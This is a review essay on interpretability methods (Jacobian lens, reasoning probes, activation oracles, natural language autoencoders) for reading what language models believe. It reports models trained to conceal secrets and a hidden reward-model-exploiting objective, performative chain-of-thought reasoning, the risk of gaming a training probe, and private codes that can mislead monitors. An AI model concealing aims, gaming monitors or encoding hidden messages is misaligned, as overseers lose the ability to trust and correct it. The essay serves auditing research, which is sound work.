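Swapping the intermediate step ("ant") took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer ("6"), by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the "ant" direction might already contain some "6", so that swapping it changes the answer directly, without any reasoning about ants. If that were so, both swaps should work in the same layers. The review's author thinks the difference in timing also makes it unlikely that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne simply adds a general "Frenchness" to "capital city" without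 working out the country as a separate step. But the author adds that on some prompts in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well.

Arithmetic shows the order of the steps more clearly. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing out any steps. The lens ranked 21 highest about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only at the end. Copying activations from one run to another also showed that these depths mattered for the answer. The same kind of swap also worked on a rhyme the model had planned but not yet written.

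A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent when asked for each. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Failures were most common where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, and number swaps succeeded least often. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or store them along directions that don't match the number words.

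### Fluent Spanish, reported as French

Some of the most informative swaps failed to change what the model did. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. In the example they describe in detail, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed a Spanish passage. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. Its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in that language, and from the peseta to the franc when they asked for the old currency. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It also still noticed when a French sentence appeared in the text.

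The lens listed "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it for the task. The model apparently used one representation of the language to answer questions and another to write. Someone who asked the model what language the passage was in, or who read only the lens after the swap, would have been wrong about what was guiding the writing.

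The lens can also miss information that the model is using. In another experiment, the model continued a text broken into lines of roughly equal length, and it broke its own lines at about the right place. It must have kept track of the length somehow, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at twenty tokens, and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. A blank reading is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent something.

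### The workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues explain these results by proposing that the model has something like a *global workspace*. In neuroscience, this is a theory on which the brain has many specialized processes working separately, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. The claim about language models is similar. A small part of the activation holds concepts that the model can report, keep in mind when told to, and pass to many different operations, while most of the processing goes on elsewhere. (Whether this has anything to do with conscious experience is a separate question, on which they take no position.)

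They use the name J-space for the part that the lens can read. An activation typically contains about 25 lens directions at above-chance levels, and together these account for less than 10% of its variation. To test whether this small part is special, the researchers built a representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same step. They split this representation into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, although it contained only about 10–15% of the variation. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped the change from spreading back into the lens directions.

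Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a review was positive. Performance on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally. These results are good evidence that the lens finds a part of the activation that is especially important for multi-step reasoning.

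The researchers also tested whether the model settles on an interpretation in the layers where the workspace begins. They mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other, and switched abruptly when the proportions crossed a threshold. This is a kind of commitment, but only to which word is in the text.

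One reading comes closer to a judgment. A user reported taking Tylenol and said the pain was gone. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model was still reading the user's message. When the dose was 1,000 mg, the list included "safe". Before the same model was trained as an assistant, the list contained words like "pain" and "now" for both doses. The trained model had evidently represented something about the dose that the user hadn't stated, but the reading alone doesn't show that the model's later advice depended on it.

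The lens also offers evidence on whether a belief belongs to the model or to a character it plays. Just before Sonnet 4.5 began to speak as one of 40 characters, the lens often ranked "fictional" and "disclaimer" high, but not when it spoke as its usual self. This fits the earlier finding that truth probes mostly keep tracking the facts during ordinary role-play, though the words don't show which of the character's statements the model would reject.

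The researchers also trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. Its average dishonesty score in reports on fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked for reflections during the evaluation. Removing the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On another test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement. So what a model is disposed to say can affect its behavior even when it doesn't say it, but the second result suggests that the lens captured only part of what the training changed.

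Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who have worked on the workspace theory, note several close similarities to the human workspace in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). A transformer differs from the brain in having no loops within a single pass through its layers. For reading beliefs, this comparison matters less than whether the lens reliably finds what the model is reasoning with.

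### What outside researchers made of it

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* separates four claims: that models store intermediate results in some shared internal space, that the Jacobian lens gives better access to that space than the logit lens, that the lens is useful in practice, and that the space resembles a global workspace. The reviewer reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, and found the evidence for the first claim overwhelming. The second claim also seemed persuasive. The reviewer is more cautious about practical use, recommending the lens mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and expects it to produce many false positives and miss important things. The reviewer takes no strong view on the comparison with a global workspace.

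False positives are a particular problem for anyone looking for beliefs, because people are good at finding a story in a list of words. If the lens lists "fake" while a model reads an email, the model might think the email is fake, or the email might be about fake handbags. A list of words, like a list of features, doesn't show how its items relate to each other, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They also admit that they can't interpret some of the lists. Researchers who used the lens to look for signs of disbelief in models with planted claims relied on single words such as "false", without seeing what the words applied to.

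The restriction to single tokens makes this worse. For example, "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in a text that the model will read, can only appear as two separate words. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) developed a way around this in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. If the lens lists "black", their method has the model complete the phrase using the original text as context, which might produce "black hole" and "black coffee". It then has the model read a fixed passage with each candidate inserted in turn, records the resulting activations, and checks which one best matches the original activation.

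They tested this on 2,400 prompts that hinted at a concept of several tokens without naming it. Averaged over five open models, the method ranked the right concept in its top ten in 36.6% of cases, compared with 21.7% for an older method that needs a fixed list of concepts. When they added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, so most of the failures occurred because the method never proposed it. In one pair of puzzles, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, although one puzzle contained contradictory statements. The method listed "contradiction between the statements" only for that puzzle. This phrase is more informative than a single word would be, but the method also used the puzzle's text to generate candidates, so the text may have suggested some of the concepts it found, which were only then matched to the activation.

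The Jacobian lens also works better in some layers than in others. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, it produced mostly noise, and in the last few layers it listed the next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes it as working best in a certain range of layers. It isn't clear whether the early layers contain nothing that words could express or whether the lens fails to read what they contain. A variant called the R-lens changes how the effects of later layers enter the calculation, so that fewer errors build up as it works back to the early layers. With this variant, the success rate of Gong and colleagues rose from 36.6% to 54.5%, which suggests that the original lens was missing things. But *U-Space* (2026), which uses such lenses to study a model's uncertainty, reports no improvement in the early layers for its own task.

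### Is GPT-2 a fair test?

One independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens failed. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium (355 million). Fitting the Jacobian lens on more text did not help.

The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the word the model was about to write. The Jacobian lens also does worst of the three lenses on Sonnet 4.5 by that measure. The test marks a lens down for listing "spider" when the next word is "8", even though the lens is meant to find such unspoken steps. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. This part of the result is therefore weak evidence about how well the lenses find unspoken steps.

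A second test, which looked up to five words ahead, is harder to dismiss. The Jacobian lens still did worse, even though it takes later words into account, which might be expected to help. But this test measured how well the lens predicted one particular text, whereas the lens averages over many. The fairest test would use questions with an unspoken intermediate step, but GPT-2 may be too small to answer many of them without writing the step down. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports a better result for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. On a French prompt about the season after summer, the Jacobian lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top of its list, while the logit lens ranked them 999th or lower. This is a single prompt, and both words are translations of words in it. So far, there is good evidence that the lens works in large models, but nobody has established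 how small a model can be before it stops working.

### Predicting the answer halfway through

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers hope to monitor models by reading this text, which works only if the text reflects how the model reaches its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether models already had an answer while they still appeared to be thinking.

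The researchers used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and often requires only recalling a fact. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually require several steps. They recorded activations at every token while the models reasoned. They labeled each piece of reasoning with the letter the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct, and trained a probe to predict that letter from the activations up to a randomly chosen point in the reasoning.

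An ordinary linear probe, reading one token at a time, did little better than chance. The probe that worked was an *attention probe*, which first combines the activations of all the tokens so far:

summary = w₁ × activation 1 + w₂ × activation 2 + … + wₙ × activation n

The weights are positive and add up to one, and the probe learns which tokens to weight highly. If the model's preference appears at the tenth token and the next hundred tokens only add details, the probe can still give most of the weight to the tenth. The probe then turns the summary into a probability for each letter.

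Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other methods. In *forced answering*, they cut off the reasoning and made the model pick a letter immediately. They also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and identify which answer, if any, the first model had reached.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed an answer. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference by subtracting the probe's rate of improvement from the text reader's. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the whole reasoning and the reader's from 35% to 95%, the result is 0.60 minus 0.10, or 0.50. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning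 seems to have lagged behind its answers even on hard questions.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to answer a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. The researchers call such reasoning performative, but they offer a simpler explanation than a wish to mislead. Training mostly rewards these models for correct answers, so it does little to make them keep their reasoning short or state an answer as soon as they have one.

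The answers of smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 became predictable later in their reasoning. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. If larger models can answer more questions immediately, their written reasoning may become a worse guide to how they reached the answer, at least on questions that are easy for them.

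### A conclusion or a first guess

Even when a probe correctly predicts the final answer at the start, the model may not have reached a conclusion yet, only a first guess that usually turns out to be right. When DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of Python 3 code would print, the probe initially gave the highest probability to the Python 2 answer, and that probability rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model identified the version as Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's reading changed too. Until then, no one could have used the reading to distinguish this mistake from the settled answer about the New World Order.

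The probe's probabilities were well calibrated, in that the model chose answers the probe rated at 90% about 90% of the time. A researcher can therefore estimate how often the model will keep its first guess, but not which guesses it would still reconsider. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions as soon as the probe reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. The remaining reasoning evidently made no difference to the answer for most of these questions.

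They also looked for moments when a model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realization. If a model does these things when it is already sure, they would be part of the performance. According to the paper's summary, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot, but the measured difference is smaller than that suggests. They made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's reading stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the others. There was no consistent pattern in whether the reading changed before or after the model wrote that it had changed its mind.

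The answers to some questions can be predicted from their wording, so a probe could guess them without learning anything about the model's reasoning. A good control is a classifier that sees only the question, like the baselines Kazei used for predicting mistakes. The Gemini reader can't act as this control, because its instructions discouraged it from working out the answer itself. Part of the gap between the probe and the reader could therefore come from easy questions. Forced answering helps because it shows that the model can give the answer at that point. But it also adds a request to the text, and the model may settle on an answer only in response to that request, as in Shkolnikov's game of secret choices.

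*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports a contrary result, but such results depend heavily on the type of probe. Its author gave Gemma 3 27B 500 difficult questions with two options each and trained linear probes on single tokens from the last 100 tokens of its reasoning, which averaged about 260 tokens. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and rose sharply only in the last ten. The author concluded that the model mostly works out its answer at the end. But single-token probes also failed on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, where attention probes succeeded, so the answer may have been present in a form that single-token probes couldn't detect. The questions were also harder, and 500 examples are few for training probes on activations with thousands of numbers.

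*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a stricter definition of reasoning that comes after the conclusion. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive steps and force an answer each time, and they count the steps after the model has committed to its answer as theater. They also train a probe to recognize such steps, but they keep its score separate from the definition because the score is only a substitute for the test that takes less computation. The distinction matters because they then use the probe in training to discourage a model from writing needless steps, and the model could learn to get a good score without reasoning any more honestly.

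The researchers take several precautions against this. The probe reads activations from an unchanged copy of the model as it processes the new text, so the model in training can affect the score only through what it writes. Judges who don't see the probe's scores assess the reasoning separately. The researchers also compare the results with those of a simple length penalty, since any method that shortens reasoning will remove some needless steps at the end. Without that comparison, readers could easily conclude that the probe had detected a conclusion when the training had only taught the model to stop sooner.

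Even a probe that passed all these tests would detect the answer a model is going to give, which may differ from the answer it believes. If a user hints that the answer is B and the model is going to go along with the hint, the probe should predict B with high confidence. The Gemma study used the correct answers as labels instead, but these misstate the model's belief whenever it believes a wrong answer. To find a model that believes C but is arguing for B, researchers would need to measure what it believes as well as predict what it will say.

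## Tools that translate activations into sentences

A lens that lists the word "fake" doesn't show whether the model doubts an email or is reading about counterfeit handbags. A sentence could make this clear, and researchers have trained language models, called activation verbalizers, to describe activations in sentences. Verbalizers are much easier to use than a probe or a lens, but they can write fluently about an activation even when what they write is false.

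### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. Earlier researchers had trained such readers for narrow tasks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to build one that could answer any question about a model's activations. Their oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with some extra training. Its prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question:

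Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

Each of the first three question marks is a placeholder. In one of the oracle's early layers, a program adds the saved activation to the placeholder's vector, after rescaling it to the same length:

new vector = placeholder's vector + (length of placeholder's vector) × activation / (length of activation)

If the placeholder's vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the saved activation is (0, 2), the program scales the activation to length 5, giving (0, 5), and adds it to the placeholder's vector. The oracle then processes the result, (3, 9), like any other token's vector.

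The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the activations came from conversations in which a hidden instruction told the model how to talk, for example like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about the model's manner. In others, the activations came from texts, and the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a statement was true. In most examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the source of the activations. These examples need no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

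Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models trained to keep secrets. Another group had trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, in which each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never uses it. The word doesn't appear in the prompt, so an oracle can't copy it from there. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the ordinary Gemma, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. It also did better than those earlier methods at identifying a user's gender when a model had been trained to conceal it, and at finding a coded instruction that a model was secretly following. But prompting the model to complete a sentence like "The secret is" revealed the coded instruction more often than the oracle did.

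### Right answers for the wrong reason

An oracle's answer may reflect its own inferences rather than the model's. Anthropic, some of whose researchers helped develop the method, gives the example of a model whose activations encode several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationalities might infer that from the facts. Probes have the same weakness, but an oracle can infer far more because it is a complete language model.

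*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports tests of the released oracles for Qwen3 and describes two ways they can answer correctly without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. The first is *text inversion*, in which an oracle recovers the text from the activations and answers from that. It can do this because most of its training teaches it to recover nearby words. If the text has just mentioned modular arithmetic, an oracle that describes the model as unsure about modular arithmetic may only be repeating the topic. An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. The oracle for Qwen is a copy of Qwen, so if someone asks it what Qwen is hiding about Tiananmen Square, it can answer from what it learned about the same events.

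The researchers designed three tasks in which recovering the text would not help, and the oracles performed at or slightly above chance. When the oracles had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, they gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, for every problem. They could not reliably detect when a model's reasoning rationalized the user's preferred answer. They also failed to detect when a problem lacked a necessary fact. When the researchers compared identical phrases from the model's reasoning about complete and incomplete problems, the oracle classified both the same way in 53 of 54 cases.

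The arithmetic result may be partly due to the choice of layer. The oracles read activations from the middle of the network, where the model may not have finished the calculation. They did better at some other tasks, such as detecting that someone was steering a model before the steering affected its text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that training an oracle for one narrow task usually made it as good as a linear probe, but never clearly better. It recommends comparing every oracle with a monitor that sees only the text. In a test of whether oracles could identify why a model was about to backtrack, they needed activations from about 20 tokens to match a text-only monitor and did better with 50.

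An oracle may also learn not to report information that the model it was trained on conceals. Auditors would naturally train an oracle on the model they suspect, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines what happens when that model has a secret word. The resulting oracles became worse at naming that word but could still name others. A linear probe could find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had picked it up from the activation but failed to report it. The oracle was usually confident in its wrong answers, so an auditor could not rely on its confidence to spot them.

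### A description that can rebuild the activation

An oracle needs a question, and auditors often don't know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a method that describes an activation without needing a question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it rebuilds the activation from English text instead of a list of features. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study (the target).

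The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt for a description, in which the activation replaces one token's vector. It writes four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* takes this description as input. It has only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. A learned formula then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

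At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points, save the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a model must be "thinking about" at that point. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Opus is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the target.

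The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that gave the smallest errors, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. Both work to reduce the same loss:

loss = average of (distance between original and rebuilt activation)²

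A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing similar to what it produced after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

The researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of (distance between original and average activation)²

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor produces (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, the squared error is 0.18 each time, so the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0. The fraction was typically around 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and the finished NLAs for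 three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. To check for hidden codes, the researchers shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and found that the reconstructions became only slightly worse. They also tested the descriptions on questions with known answers. Accuracy improved during training, though sometimes not by much. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions.

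### From rabbit to mouse

An NLA also makes it possible to test a description by editing it. The researchers run the reconstructor on the original and the edited description and steer the target with the difference:

steering vector = activation rebuilt from edited description − activation rebuilt from original description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then added the steering vector at the line break. With a strong enough vector, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

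The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were strange, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had found the planned rhyme.

Steering toward "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took five NLA descriptions of one token in the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and steered the model with the average difference this made. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did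 with a random steering vector.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as if its prompt had mentioned a penalty for even numbers. The state that changed could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer. The experiment shows that the model used the information, but not which of these states changed. The behavior was also fragile. It changed with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

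### The contest to find a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in Anthropic's contest to uncover a model's hidden aim. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The study supposedly found 52 flaws shared by all reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these flaws and hide that it was doing so.

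The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to establish that the target knew its odd behavior exploited known flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders could provide a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that linked it to reward models. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions, and found a phrase like "known reward model biases".

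NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data. They did not help auditors who could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because those auditors found the invented study almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

Even with an NLA, auditors without training data failed at least 85% of the time, and their success depended on which layer the NLA read. The researchers chose a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for flaws in reward models. NLA outputs from a later layer described individual quirks but did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

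The NLA also started as a copy of the target, so its verbalizer had already learned about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as drawing out the target's hidden knowledge, but the verbalizer may have produced the explanation from what it had already learned about the quirk. An auditor may not care whether the knowledge came from the activation or the verbalizer's own weights, but the difference matters for the claim that the sentences translate the activation.

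### Informative descriptions, mostly false claims

NLAs often produce false claims about the text the target has just read. For the rabbit couplet, the NLA's inventions included a line about wearing a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs are more accurate about themes than details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA's output had the right subject but included a source that wasn't in the text. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% about names and 24% about other details.

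The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models are less accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the NLAs' claims with the source texts. It found that 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, depending on the NLA. Yet when the model saw only the description, it could pick the text's real continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time, so the descriptions still contained a great deal of information.

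False claims in an NLA's description can help to rebuild an activation. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA's description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These names are wrong, but a reconstructor could use them because they indicate that the text had just given someone's real name and roughly how that name ended.

Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs with Anthropic's method, and the share of unsupported claims rose as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that this share stayed roughly constant in their own NLAs. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful.

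If the loss favored true descriptions, training should correct a verbalizer that starts with false ones. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by having Claude write false summaries for the warm start. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% explained by a control that started with ordinary summaries. But 99.3% of its claims did not fit the text. Even in the control, the share of claims that fit the text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

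Part of the explanation may be that the false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly. The reconstructor relies heavily on that word, since an NLA trained only on the passage about the last token reached 0.67. More encouragingly, when the researchers added a demand for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, reinforcement learning soon removed it, because a sentence that is always the same doesn't help to identify an activation. These results come from one small, older model and a small dataset. But the NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims with a lower fraction of variance explained, so the score is a poor measure of truth.

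### What the reconstruction depends on

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in the descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The method changes one claim to a false alternative and measures how much the reconstruction suffers:

dependence on the claim = score with the original description − score with the changed description

On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Suppose a description mentions a trial in Boston and scores 0.84. If it still scores 0.83 after "Boston" becomes "Denver", the reconstruction hardly depends on the city. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, and the score fell by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of them.

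This is a lower bound because, in a control test, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A probe recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general topic. Many of the details therefore seem to be missing from the activation, in which case the verbalizer must be adding them. The reconstruction evidently depends on the general topic, since the score stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but fell sharply when he removed the words that carried their content.

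Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on invented stories, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. For example, the verbalizer might write that the thief was tall whenever a story takes place at night. The reconstructor can learn that "tall" means night and rebuild the activation well, while a human reader is misled about the thief. Dingeto calls this a private code, and it developed in all five runs of the standard training. When he switched to a reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbalizer's descriptions, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

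The tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could easily miss such a code. A French translation would still describe the thief as tall, and the reconstructor might still decode that word as night.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that a high reconstruction score cannot guarantee that people will understand a description correctly. If a verbalizer consistently swapped "honest" and "deceptive" and the reconstructor swapped them back before doing anything else, every reconstruction would stay the same, but anyone reading the descriptions would believe the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B, but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

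Denamganaï also tested directly whether the descriptions help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. For each of nearly 100 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account and several false versions that changed one or two claims. Another model then ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description. Denamganaï compared its score with what it achieved using a description from the wrong conversation:

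gain = (score with the right description − score with a wrong one) / (perfect score − score with a wrong one)

If a judge scores 0.40 with the wrong description and 0.55 with the right one, the gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The measured gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% for a judge that read the conversation itself. Replacing the NLA with an activation oracle gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. Private conventions did not explain the difference.

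An auditor can usually read the conversation, so a more important test is whether an NLA reveals something the conversation doesn't. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to find out whether the hint had caused their answers. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had, but the NLAs' descriptions contained little of this information and never mentioned the hint.

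### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction test rewards a description for identifying an activation, whereas people want the description to explain what the activation does. They imagine describing a state as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adding that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as it moved the rebuilt activation.

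Šekrst and Geld contrast this with the Dallas experiment, in which researchers checked an attribution graph by replacing the features that represent Texas and watching Claude's answer change. If the explanation had been wrong, the experiment could have shown it. They accept the rabbit and reward experiments, which are also tests of this kind, as evidence that the states affect the output, but point out that this evidence comes from steering and not from the reconstruction score.

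They are right that a good reconstruction score is no reason to believe an NLA's description of what a model is thinking, though their argument doesn't show that such descriptions are usually wrong. This weakness in the score matters most for sentences about a model's beliefs and intentions, which nobody can check against the source text.

### The developers' working rules

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes rather than details, give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and check important findings with another method. They have some evidence for these rules. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate about themes than details, and its claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in its descriptions of earlier tokens. Removing true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this effect was too noisy to identify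 which individual claims were true.

They also prefer unprompted descriptions to answers from an oracle. If someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. A mention of Russian in an unprompted description is harder to dismiss as a guess. When they turned their own verbalizers into oracles, simple changes to the wording of the questions shifted the scores by up to 10%.

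Looking for themes is a sensible response to the false details that Dingeto and Lek and colleagues found, but a theme, like a word listed by a lens, is rarely enough to show what a chatbot believes. In Denamganaï's test, the false accounts mostly shared the theme of the true one, and the descriptions gave little help in those cases.

Repetition helps filter out random inventions, but it is less useful against consistent mistakes, because a verbalizer that makes a wrong assumption at one token may well make it again at the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they tested this rule only on claims about the text, so nobody knows how well it works for claims about a model's reasoning.

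Independent checks are the best answer to the critics. In the Opus 4.6 audit, for example, researchers used attribution graphs and training data to confirm what the NLA had suggested. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing where people need them most, since nobody has an independent record of a real model's hidden aims or of whether it believes it is being tested. Their objection is somewhat too strong, because researchers can still change the prompt or the activations and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. But the results often fit several explanations, as they did in the reward experiment. An NLA is therefore much better at suggesting what a model might believe than at establishing what it does believe.

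### Attempts to repair the tools

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to make the descriptions more truthful. They gave the verbalizer the activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B instead of one, along with a weighted mixture of activations from earlier tokens. They also used a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training. This made the claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague descriptions.

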